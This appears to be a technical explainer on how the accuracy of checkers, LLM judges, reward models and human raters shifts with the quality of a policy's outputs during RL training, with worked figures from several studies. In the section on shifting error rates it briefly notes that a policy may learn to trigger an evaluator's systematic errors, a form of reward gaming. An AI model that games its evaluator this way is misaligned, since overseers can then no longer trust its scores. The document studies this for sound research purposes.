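# When evaluator accuracy depends on the quality of what the policy produces

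## Policies, evaluators and the ways to count an evaluator's errors

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Its developers then train it further, in large part by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts and adjusting the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores come from an evaluator, which may be a program, another model or a person. Evaluators make mistakes, and how often depends partly on what they evaluate. An evaluator that rarely errs on one model's answers may err often on another's. Because training changes what a model writes, it can also change the evaluator's error rate, even if the evaluator stays the same.

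*Policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, means the model being trained. A policy produces each possible output with some probability, and training changes those probabilities. Given a mathematics problem, for example, it might produce the right answer one time in five and various wrong answers the rest of the time.

### How verdicts turn into training

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks a round of training into four steps. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, and the evaluator scores each one. The algorithm then compares each score with the group's average. Finally, it changes the policy's parameters so that answers scoring above the average become more probable and those scoring below it become less probable. The next round starts from this slightly different policy.

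This is the core of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier methods needed a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how well the policy could expect to do. GRPO does without it and takes the group's own average as the yardstick, with 64 answers per question in the original work. The quantity that drives the update is the advantage:

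advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes eight answers, and the evaluator gives 1 to those it accepts and 0 to the rest. If it accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others gets about −0.38. If it accepts seven, each of those gets about +0.38 and the rejected answer gets about −2.65. If all eight scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. An individual wrong acceptance therefore affects the policy most where the policy mostly fails, and an individual wrong rejection affects it most where it mostly succeeds.

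Rejection sampling is simpler. The policy generates many answers, developers discard those the evaluator rejects, and they fine-tune the model on the rest as if an expert had written them. With a reward model, which gives graded scores, developers keep the top-scoring answers. The name comes from statistics, where it describes drawing from a distribution that is easy to sample and discarding the draws that fail a test. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field.

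An evaluator's errors do different damage in rejection sampling and GRPO. Rejection sampling trains the policy to imitate wrongly accepted answers and discards wrongly rejected ones. GRPO also learns from rejected answers, so when the evaluator rejects a correct answer, GRPO trains the policy away from it.

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared GRPO and rejection sampling on the same counting problems, using an exact checker and a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Using 73 prompts that the starting model solved sometimes but not always, GRPO reached 77.8% on test problems and rejection sampling 66.9%, roughly the starting model's score (67.3%). Part of the gap arose because rejection sampling drew all its answers once, from the starting model. Running three rounds, with fresh answers from the updated model, recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. In a similar comparison in *DeepSeekMath*,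 fine-tuning on fresh samples matched fine-tuning on samples drawn once from the starting model early in training, and did clearly better later, once the policy had moved away from its starting point.

In one-off rejection sampling, the evaluator grades only the starting model, so only its error rates on that model's outputs matter. Under GRPO, or any other method that keeps drawing new samples as the policy trains, the evaluator has to grade a policy that changes at every step.

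### What does the grading

A *checker* is a program that accepts or rejects an output by comparing it with a reference answer or by running tests on it. Checkers take little compute and are consistent, but they can be very literal. If the reference answer is "1/2", a program that compares strings will reject "0.5", even though the two are equal. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers. Depending on the configuration, they accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of answers that were the reference answer in another notation.

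An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted or trained to grade outputs, with or without a reference answer or written rubric. A *reward model* is a model trained on preference data, usually records of which of two answers people liked better, to give any output a numerical score. *Human raters* grade or compare outputs. Their time is expensive, so developers mostly use their comparisons to train a reward model, which then scores the outputs.

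Developers combine these in practice. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), simple checkers and test cases work well for tasks that are easy to verify, and developers have traditionally relied on reward models for the rest. For its V4 models, DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model. Instead, the policy itself uses rubrics to grade outputs on the harder tasks, and DeepSeek trains the policy's judging and writing together. In such a set-up, both the evaluator and the outputs change during training.

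### Rates, precision and Youden's J

In the simplest case, every output is either correct or wrong, and the evaluator either accepts or rejects it. Two numbers then describe the evaluator. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct outputs it accepts, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs it accepts. Some papers instead give the complements, which are the false negative rate (1 − TPR) and the true negative rate (1 − FPR).

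Both rates depend on what counts as correct, which someone has to choose. Gupta and Joshi point out that when an evaluator accepts a right answer reached through faulty reasoning, the result is a true positive if the aim is right answers and a false positive if the aim is sound reasoning.

*Youden's J*, a measure from the assessment of medical tests, is the difference between the two:

J = TPR − FPR

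If acceptance earns a score of 1 in training, correct outputs score TPR on average and wrong ones score FPR, so J is how much more a correct output scores on average than a wrong one. A perfect evaluator has a J of 1. When J is zero, the evaluator's verdicts carry no information about correctness, and when J is negative, it accepts wrong outputs more often than correct ones. Chaudhry tested the zero case by rewarding answers by coin flip, and test accuracy fell from 67.3% to 47.7%. This was a single run, but it suggests that training with an uninformative evaluator can still change the policy.

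Real evaluators differ a lot on this measure. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, giving it a J of about 0.90. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, giving it a J of about 0.50.

*Precision* is the share of accepted outputs that are correct. It matters most directly for rejection sampling, since the accepted outputs are the training set. Unlike TPR, FPR and J, it depends on how often the policy is right in the first place. Write q for that share:

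precision = (TPR × q) / (TPR × q + FPR × (1 − q))

Consider an evaluator with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, and let it grade 1,000 outputs from each of three policies.

| Policy is right | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 45 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 32% |
| 50% of the time | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 90% |
| 95% of the time | 855 of 950 | 5 of 50 | 99.4% |

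The evaluator is equally good in every row. It gives the right verdict 90% of the time and has a J of 0.8. Yet about two thirds of the answers it accepts from the weakest policy are wrong, because that policy produces so many wrong answers.

The odds that an accepted output is correct equal the policy's odds of producing a correct output multiplied by TPR/FPR, which is 9 here. For the weakest policy, acceptance raises the odds from 1:19 to 9:19. J alone does not determine precision. For example, an evaluator with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of zero also has a J of 0.8, but everything it accepts is correct, however weak the policy.

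The same effect shows up outside training. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well language models detect faulty citations in academic papers, where the faulty citations are the rare ones. If 2% of citations are faulty, only 4.0% of those GPT-5.1 flags are actually faulty. Gemini 2.5 Flash catches fewer faulty citations but raises far fewer false alarms, so 9.3% of those it flags are faulty.

Low precision does not mean that filtering fails. For the weakest policy in the table, the accepted outputs are correct 32% of the time against 5% before filtering, which is a large improvement. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call this difference the verifier gain. It is what a user would get in the limit by asking a model again and again until the evaluator accepts an answer. A little algebra turns it into

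gain = J × q × (1 − q) / (share of outputs accepted)

so filtering helps whenever J is positive and hurts whenever J is negative. For the evaluator in the table the gain is 27 points at 5%, 40 points at 50% and 4 points at 95%. It peaks at 50 points, for a policy that is right a quarter of the time.

Under the very optimistic assumptions that fine-tuning reproduced the accepted outputs exactly and the evaluator's rates held, each round would multiply the odds by nine. A policy that began at 5% would go to 32%, then 81%, then 97%. In this idealised picture, with fixed rates and a positive J, a weak start only delays improvement.

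A policy is strong on some prompts and weak on others, so the evaluator's precision varies from prompt to prompt within one training run. In Chaudhry's mixed set, 34 of the 100 prompts were hard, and the starting model was right on them about 9% of the time. They supplied only 595 of the 7,961 answers that his exact checker kept. If he had used the evaluator in the table instead, slightly more than half of the accepted answers to the hard prompts would have been wrong. These errors would barely lower the overall precision, because most of the accepted answers would come from the easy prompts.

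Reward models need a different measure because a continuous score has no built-in threshold for acceptance. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs of answers to the same prompt that the reward model ranks in the right order, and guessing gives 50%. It can also be calculated for an accept-or-reject evaluator. If the evaluator independently scores one correct and one wrong answer, each drawn at random, and a coin flip settles ties, its expected pairwise accuracy is (1 + J)/2, or 90% for the evaluator in the table.

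Pairwise accuracy is always measured on a particular set of pairs. Benchmarks use fixed sets, whereas in training the reward model scores only what the current policy writes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, warn that benchmark accuracy may mislead when the two differ substantially. It is better to measure accuracy *on-policy*, meaning on outputs drawn from the current policy. Razin and colleagues also prove that even if a reward model orders every pair correctly, the policy can improve very slowly when its likely outputs receive nearly the same score. A reward model that separates one policy's outputs well may hardly separate another's.

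### When the rates themselves move

So far TPR and FPR have stayed fixed while the policy changed. Whether that is realistic depends on what causes the errors.

A *random error* is one whose probability depends only on whether the output is correct. An evaluator that reaches the correct verdict every time and then reverses each one with probability 0.1 makes random errors, and its TPR and FPR stay at 0.9 and 0.1 whatever the policy does. An *output-dependent error* is one whose probability also depends on other properties of the output, such as its format, its style or the kind of mistake in it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call these systematic errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, and give the example of a checker that accepts any answer close enough to the true one, or any containing a certain word. They note that such errors can make the rates change during training, because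 the policy may learn to trigger or avoid them.

A judge's FPR can change even if the policy doesn't exploit the judge, because the FPR is an average over the kinds of wrong answer the policy produces. Suppose a judge accepts 5% of answers with a plain arithmetic slip and 60% of answers with a fluent but mistaken argument. If 90% of a policy's wrong answers are slips and the rest are fluent but mistaken, the judge's FPR is 10.5%. Now suppose the judge stays the same, but training removes most of the slips, so that 80% of the remaining wrong answers are fluent but mistaken. The FPR rises to 49%.

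If the policy improved from 50% to 80% correct over that period, and the TPR stayed at 0.9, precision would slip from about 90% to 88%. With the old FPR it would have risen to 97%, so the change in FPR would cancel the whole gain in precision from the better policy. A judge that often accepts garbled or half-finished answers would instead become more reliable as those answers disappeared.

Developers have seen evaluators become less accurate as the policy changes, and they plan for it. *DeepSeekMath* warns that an old reward model may not be good enough to supervise the current policy, and its iterative version of GRPO keeps retraining the reward model on new samples mixed with 10% of older data. However, according to Gupta and Joshi, almost all published error rates for checkers and judges still come from fixed sets of outputs.

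When an evaluator's error rates change with the policy, the effect on training depends first on whether they rise or fall, and there is evidence for both. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM judges catch the errors of weak models more easily than those of strong ones, but also that judges recognise correct answers less reliably on hard problems. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), where models checked their own answers to questions about medical images, the odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong.

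These findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. The medical result compares wrong answers with right ones. An evaluator that errs more often on wrong answers will make more errors on a weak policy, even if its TPR and FPR stay the same. For example, the language model that graded MATH-500 would misjudge 33% of the outputs of a policy that is right 5% of the time, and 17% for a policy that is right 95% of the time. Zhou and colleagues compare wrong answers from weak models with wrong answers from strong ones, so the change they report is in the FPR itself.

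If an evaluator's J is lowest on poor outputs, a policy gets its worst guidance while it is weak, when good guidance would help most, and it may never improve enough to get better guidance. If J is lowest on good outputs, training starts well but runs into trouble later, when the policy's remaining mistakes are the ones the evaluator cannot detect.

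## Whether weak models' mistakes are easier to catch

LLM judges catch weak models' mistakes more often than strong models' mistakes, at least when the judges are general-purpose models with no special training in grading. Zhou and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered problems from 12 benchmarks and judged the answers of all 15 models. There were 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 in college-level knowledge, and 901 in logic, reading and graduate-level science.

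Each model wrote 64 answers to every problem. The judges graded eight of these, four correct and four wrong where the model had produced enough of each. A judge saw the problem and one answer, with no reference solution. It wrote out its reasoning and then marked the answer correct or incorrect.

Strong models fail mainly on hard problems, while weak models also fail on easy ones, so comparing all their wrong answers would mix the effect of the model's strength with the effect of the problem's difficulty. Zhou and colleagues therefore used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, and took one wrong answer per problem from each model.

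On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, so its FPR rose from 32% to 83%. This pair is the paper's chosen example, but FPR also tended to rise with the writer's strength in all three domains and for nearly all judges. The TPR changed much less; it was mostly above 0.7 and approached 1 for the strongest writers. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct answer from Qwen3-32B, its J on that model's answers would be only 0.17.

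The pattern also held for a much larger judge, for two judges that reason at length before giving a verdict, and for a prompt that made the judge solve the problem first. The judges are all models from 2024 and 2025. Current judges are much better, but so are the policies they grade, so the results are stronger evidence of the effect's direction than of its current size.

### Surface errors and polished ones

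Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to surface errors. They had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual errors, and missing final answers. The stronger the model, the less often its wrong answers had any of these faults.

In one of the paper's examples, two people each choose one of the first six primes at random, and the problem asks for the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both choose an odd prime (25 of the 36 combinations) or both choose 2 (one more), so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, then added in the combinations with an odd sum and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B, as the judge, spotted the contradiction and worked out 13/18 itself. GPT-4o overlooked the case where both choose 2 and arrived at 25/36, with every later step consistent with that early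 mistake. The same judge accepted this answer and repeated the false step in its own explanation, even though it had solved the problem correctly when judging Llama's answer.

This evidence is a correlation plus some cases. A firmer test would remove the surface errors from weak models' answers, leave the final answers wrong, and see whether judges then accepted them. But *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found something similar with a different method. Judges saw two answers to a mathematics problem and had to decide whether both, neither or only one (and which) was correct. When exactly one was correct, the judges did far better if it came from the model with the higher overall accuracy. If it came from the less accurate model, they were often right less than 20% of the time, which is worse than the 25% expected from picking one of the four verdicts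 at random.

Style may explain part of this. Stephan and colleagues predicted 70% to 75% of the verdicts from simple features of the wording, such as sequences of parts of speech. But a judge that works out its own answer may also make the same mistake as the stronger model, and then prefer the wrong answer because it matches its own. Their figures don't distinguish between the two explanations.

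Different judges often accept the same wrong answers. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed eight LLM judges' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, all from Llama-3.1-70B. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the false positive rate from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same procedure cut the false positive rate by a quarter, so shared errors are more of a problem in some domains than in others.

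### Two error rates from the same programs

Earlier work on computer code seems to contradict this. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) asked whether a weak model could match a strong one by writing programs until one passed the tests. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks whose tests cover only some of the ways a program can go wrong. Extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more tests. They used the original tests as the evaluator and counted a program as correct if it passed the extended tests.

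They sampled at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+, and 50 on MBPP+. Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the extended tests more often. This limits how much resampling can help. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's passing programs are, the weak model cannot match it, however many attempts it makes. For this reason, several of the models they tested could not match GPT-4o.

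Something similar happens within a single model. Tasks that take many attempts tend to be harder, so a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Stroebl and colleagues also conclude that a training dataset built by rejection sampling against weak tests will contain wrong programs labelled as right.

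They call the quantity they measured a false positive rate, but it is the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is 1 minus precision:

P(wrong | accepted)

Zhou and colleagues measured the FPR in the usual sense:

P(accepted | wrong)

The two can move in opposite directions, because precision also depends on how often the model is right.

Iyengar used the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released to calculate the FPR in the usual sense, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests. On HumanEval it rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy and its FPR was 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP. FPR also rose with accuracy for three models on a set of competitive programming problems. Iyengar presents this as a replication, although Stroebl and colleagues measured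 a different quantity, the share of passing programs that are wrong. Together, the two analyses show that a weak model's wrong programs pass the tests less often, but its passing programs are wrong more often.

Because the extended suites include the original tests, a correct program always passes the original tests. The TPR is therefore 1, and passing multiplies a program's odds of being correct by 1/FPR. Precision rises with model strength only if the odds of being correct grow by a larger factor than the FPR, which grows by a factor of about 21, from 1.5% to 31%. The table applies these two error rates to 10,000 programs from each of three imaginary models.

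| Model is right | FPR | Correct programs passing | Wrong programs passing | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 1.5% | 1,000 | 135 of 9,000 | 88% |
| 60% of the time | 31% | 6,000 | 1,240 of 4,000 | 83% |
| 90% of the time | 31% | 9,000 | 310 of 1,000 | 97% |

If the share of correct answers rises from 10% to 90%, the odds that an answer is correct increase by a factor of 81, which easily outweighs the higher false positive rate. Precision falls if the share rises only to 60%, because the odds then increase by a factor of only 13.5, which is too little to offset the higher false positive rate.

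The right measure depends on the training method. In rejection sampling, a weak policy usually gets a dataset with a larger share of wrong answers, as Stroebl and colleagues warned. Under GRPO, J (TPR minus FPR) is the better measure, and by J the weakest model gets the clearest signal. With a TPR of 1, J is 0.985 at an FPR of 1.5% and 0.69 at an FPR of 31%.

Zhou and colleagues restricted their comparison to tasks that all the models got wrong, but Iyengar does not describe doing this when comparing FPRs. GPT-4o fails on few HumanEval tasks, and these may be the ones with the least thorough original tests. Part of the rise in FPR could then come from which tasks strong models fail, rather than from how well hidden their bugs are. The result would be much the same for a policy in training, since its remaining mistakes would be concentrated on the tasks with the poorest tests.

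### Leniency, familiarity and lost accuracy

A higher FPR on strong models' answers may mean that the evaluator is more lenient towards all of those answers, right or wrong, or that it is worse at telling the right ones from the wrong ones.

Iyengar found that reward models accepted a larger model's wrong answers more often mostly because they scored all its answers higher, right or wrong. Iyengar compared the scores that 19 reward models gave to MATH-500 answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. With one fixed threshold for acceptance, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar set the threshold separately for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, about what would be expected by chance.

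This kind of leniency does little harm under GRPO, because raising every score in a group by the same amount cancels out. A filter with a fixed cut-off would let through more mistakes as the policy improved, until someone reset it. Test suites and judges that return only yes or no have no threshold to reset. The finding is based on two models from one family and one benchmark, and the count of 19 reward models doesn't measure how far each one shifted.

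Leniency probably explains part of what Zhou and colleagues saw as well, since their judges also accepted more of the strong models' correct answers. One way to remove its effect is to make the judge choose between a right and a wrong answer from the same model. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, with judges they trained for the purpose. They used olympiad-style mathematics problems and two groups of models, a weaker one that was right about 25% of the time and a stronger one that was right about 45%. They trained nine judges on each group's answers, one for each combination of three base models and three training recipes.

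All nine judges trained on weak models' answers were less accurate on pairs from strong models than on pairs from weak ones. Training on strong models' answers instead improved accuracy on the strong models' pairs in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points, but eight of the nine resulting judges were less accurate on pairs from weak models than on pairs from strong ones. The results for the first set of judges would fit the idea that strong models' mistakes are harder to catch. But if that were true for every judge, and nothing else mattered, the judges trained on strong models' answers should also have been more accurate on the weak models' pairs.

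Familiarity therefore seems to matter more in this experiment than how well the mistakes are hidden. The losses were smaller when judges moved from strong answers to weak ones than the other way round. If unfamiliarity does equal harm in both directions, the difference suggests that strong models' answers are still somewhat harder to judge. But this may partly be because the strong models' pairs probably came from harder problems. Singh and colleagues could form a pair only where a model was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, which excludes the problems that strong models always solve and those that weak models never solve.

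An important exception is that a judge or reward model trained on strong models' outputs may grade a weak policy less accurately than a strong one, even if the weak policy's mistakes are cruder.

### Hard problems

When a policy rarely succeeds on a prompt, either the policy is weak or the problem is hard, and these two causes affect judges differently. Zhou and colleagues measured each problem's difficulty by the 15 models' average solve rate and sorted the problems into four equal groups. The TPR rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest, while the FPR showed no consistent trend.

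The judges rejected correct answers to hard problems largely because they tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one problem, two people have identical bags of five coloured balls. One moves a random ball to the other's bag, and the other then moves a random ball back. The probability that the bags end up the same is 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, got this right, but GPT-4o, as the judge, calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections included a solving mistake like this in the explanation. The rest must have had other causes, or mistakes that the analysis missed.

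On multiple-choice questions, a judge can do worse than chance. If it always picks the same wrong option and accepts only answers that match it, it rejects every correct answer, so its TPR is zero. With three options, and wrong answers split evenly between the two wrong ones, it accepts half of the wrong answers, so its J is −0.5. With ten options, J would be about −0.11, and with open-ended answers it would be close to zero. Zhou and colleagues give this as the reason judges scored below chance on the hardest reasoning questions, some of which had only three possible answers.

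A policy that fails on easy problems is therefore judged much more reliably than one that fails on hard problems. Its mistakes on easy problems tend to be crude, and the judge can probably solve those problems itself. On hard problems, the judge may reject the few correct answers the policy produces, and early in training those are the most important answers to reward.

During a training run on a fixed set of prompts, the policy gets stronger while the problems stay equally hard. If the differences between models also hold between stages of one model's training, the judge's FPR should rise over the run and its TPR should stay level or rise a little. If developers add harder problems as the policy improves, the TPR should fall as well. These predictions are extrapolations, because none of these experiments followed a single policy as it trained against the judge.

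The split is also less clear-cut than the main results suggest. The two reasoning judges that Zhou and colleagues tested caught more mistakes on easier problems. Iyengar found that both the TPR and the FPR of a pool of judges varied with difficulty on GPQA, and also that a language model grading software fixes was more lenient on easy issues. Difficulty seems to affect the TPR fairly reliably, but its effect on the FPR depends on the judge and the task.

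The same division appears when a judge filters answers. On fairly easy mathematics problems, which the models solved 70% to 80% of the time on average, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap fell to 2.5 points. In general, weak and middling models gained most from filtering. Their mistakes being easier to catch can explain only part of this, because a model that is nearly always right has little room to improve. On the hardest problems, filtering added 10 points or less, whether the judge was GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

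### The judge's own ability

Zhou and colleagues found that better solvers were generally better judges, with a correlation above 0.9 on problems of medium difficulty. The link was weaker on the easiest and hardest problems. In one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet they judged equally well, with a J of about 0.4. In the easiest group, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their J differed by about 0.2.

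The link is weaker still within a single judge. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges answer questions from 21 tasks and then grade three generally weaker models' answers to the same questions. They tested whether a judge was more likely to grade an answer correctly if it had solved that question itself.

The analysis had to allow for the judges' strong bias towards approval. On average, they declared 11 to 22 percentage points more answers correct than really were. Such a judge looks accurate whenever the answer is right, and answers are more often right on easy questions, which the judge can also solve. Solving and judging can therefore appear linked only because success at both rises on easier questions. With the correctness of the graded answer held constant, the correlation between solving and judging was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and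 dataset, and never above 0.5.

The measure itself keeps some of these numbers low. If a judge solves 97% of the questions and grades 90% of the answers correctly, the ordinary correlation between the two cannot exceed about 0.53, even if it misjudges every question it fails to solve. But the raw scores also show that a judge can solve a question and still approve a wrong answer to it, like the judge in the example of the primes. Lin and colleagues looked at questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, that the judge had solved and the other model had got wrong. Even capable judges such as Llama 3.1 405B scored only about 60% on these, although two Gemini models did well.

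Showing the judge its own earlier answer as a reference closes much of this gap. It raised the correlation by about 0.35 on average, to above 0.5 in 22 of the 33 combinations. But on MMLU-Pro, it improved grading only for judges that could solve more than half of the questions themselves. Weaker judges too often compared good answers with a bad reference. A weak judge that grades against its own answers will reject correct answers mostly on the problems it cannot solve, regardless of how crude or polished the wrong answers are.

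## Ambiguous, badly formatted and degenerate outputs

The judges in Zhou and colleagues' experiments graded one answer at a time, on problems with a definite solution. Evaluators used in training also rank answers against each other, apply vague criteria and match strings. In these tasks, poor output can cause evaluation errors that have little to do with how hard its mistakes are to spot.

### Pairs of similar quality

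Evaluators contradict themselves and each other most when two answers are about equally good. The standard description of this is the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models. If answers A and B have qualities a and b, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/s))

where s is the amount of noise in the judgement, usually set to 1. With a gap of 2, the evaluator prefers the worse answer 12% of the time. With a gap of 0.2 it does so 45% of the time. Three independent comparisons, with the majority deciding, would order the first pair correctly 96% of the time, whereas the second pair would need about 270 comparisons to reach 95%.

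Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, measured the effect on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability. Six small LLM judges compared each pair twice, once in each order. The table gives the share of pairs on which each judge chose the same text both times, for the quarter of pairs closest together in the teachers' ratings and the quarter furthest apart. The last column is the correlation between each judge's overall ranking and the teachers'.

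| Judge | Same choice, close pairs | Same choice, far pairs | Correlation with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% | 0.755 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 0.788 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 0.830 |

On close pairs, Gemma-3-4B nearly always picked whichever text came first, yet its ranking was about as good as that of GPT-5.4-nano. Brocai and Becker explain this with the Bradley–Terry formula. Reversing a verdict changes the log-probability of the data by exactly the gap between the two texts' scores, so mistakes on close pairs barely affect the ranking compared with mistakes on far pairs. Across 12 combinations of judge and text collection, consistency on far pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy. For close pairs the correlation was only 0.25,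 too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample of 12.

In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained models directly on preference pairs and found that improving accuracy on weak preferences while lowering it on strong ones can make the model's own writing worse.

Misranking two answers of similar quality does little harm when ranking a fixed set of texts, but it can matter more in GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. A group of nearly equal answers therefore produces advantages as large as a group with wide differences, and if the scores differ mainly by noise, the policy learns from the noise. Random noise should average out over many steps, but a consistent evaluator bias, such as preferring the longer of two similar answers, will not.

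### What the HelpSteer3 audit can show

Human annotators should follow the same pattern. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) looked for it in HelpSteer3, a public set of over 40,000 human comparisons. They hid one annotator's vote at a time, kept the cases where the remaining annotators agreed on the better answer, and checked whether the hidden vote agreed too.

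Annotators rated the strength of each preference from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). When the remaining votes averaged 1 to 1.5, the hidden vote agreed with them in 96.35% of 3,236 cases. When they averaged above 1.5, it always agreed, in 1,864 cases of medium strength and 2,065 of high strength. Agreement differed by 3.65 percentage points between the weakest and strongest preferences (95% interval 2.98 to 4.32).

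The two perfect scores look too good, and the way the dataset was filtered probably explains them. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people compare each pair, with no option to call it a tie. They kept the three scores that agreed best and dropped the pair if these still differed by more than 2. Suppose this means the distance between the highest and lowest scores, with preferences for the other answer counted as negative. Scores of +2, +2 and −1 would then be 3 apart, and the pair would be dropped. A pair could survive disagreement about which answer was better only if all three annotators chose "slightly better". Such pairs can appear only in the weakest group, so the 100% figures follow from the filter.

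The audit is therefore weak evidence about how human error varies with the gap. Khorasani and colleagues warn that the perfect scores do not imply universal agreement in HelpSteer3, and that they cannot tell a larger difference in quality from the same difference judged with less noise. Chittepu and colleagues point out that the strength labels may also be inconsistent, even when annotators agree on which answer is better.

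The filter also makes annotators look more reliable than they are. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance, penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. It is 0.890 for HelpSteer3. Wang and colleagues report 0.878 for its predecessor, HelpSteer2, over the 9,125 pairs left after similar filtering, but *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports 0.389 over 12,000 pairs. Filtering probably explains most of that difference.

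### Two bad answers and two good ones

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference in quality between two answers, so two very bad answers are as easy to order as two excellent ones if each pair is one point apart. Bad pairs would be harder to order only if the noise, s, grew as quality fell. Khorasani and colleagues let s vary between prompts, but every pair of answers to the same prompt shares one value.

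No study seems to have compared evaluator accuracy on pairs of bad answers and pairs of good answers with the same gap in quality. This would be difficult, because preferences alone can be used to estimate only the ratio of the gap to the noise in the evaluator's judgements. If an evaluator chooses inconsistently between two bad answers, its judgement may be noisy, or the answers may be almost equal in quality. Telling these explanations apart would require an independent measure of quality.

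Existing preference data also contains few pairs in which both responses are bad. HelpSteer3's annotators could mark a comparison "neither response is valid", and Wang and colleagues removed every pair that even one annotator had marked that way. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs has learned from few comparisons between two bad answers, yet a weak policy produces mostly bad answers.

Either bad answers or good answers could be harder to rank. Bad answers can fail in unrelated ways, such as ignoring the question or inventing facts, which leaves no obvious way to compare them. Good answers may differ only in fine points. The limited indirect evidence suggests that good answers are also hard to rank, at least for judges that score one answer at a time. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate the better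 and the worse answer to each of 5,000 prompts. The ratings bunched near the top of the scale. Some judges gave even the worse answers an average of 7 to 8 out of 10, and on a five-point scale Llama 70B gave both answers the same rating in 42.5% of cases. Poor answers have more of the scale to spread over, but the study did not match pairs by their gap in quality, so it doesn't settle whether good or bad answers are harder to rank.

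Human data may not settle the question for LLM judges either. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) separated the quality of 1,600 summaries from how hard each was to judge after controlling for quality. LLM judges and humans agreed moderately on quality, with a correlation of 0.37, and much less on which summaries were hard to judge. Brocai and Becker think that judges and humans agree on which cases are hard, which may be true when the difficulty comes from closeness.

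Ranking is more clearly difficult when a policy's outputs are all alike. Brocai and Becker note that the gaps between responses shrink when a prompt draws uniformly weak or uniformly strong ones. An evaluator therefore has little basis for ranking the outputs of a weak policy that always fails in the same way, or of a strong policy that always succeeds. It should have no trouble when a weak policy occasionally produces something good, because the gaps are then wide.

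### Outputs with more than one defensible rating

Some disagreement between annotators has little to do with how close the answers are in quality. In one of the datasets in *Diverging Preferences*, four annotators compared each pair of answers. On about 39% of the pairs, they disagreed about which answer was better, even though at least one had more than a slight preference.

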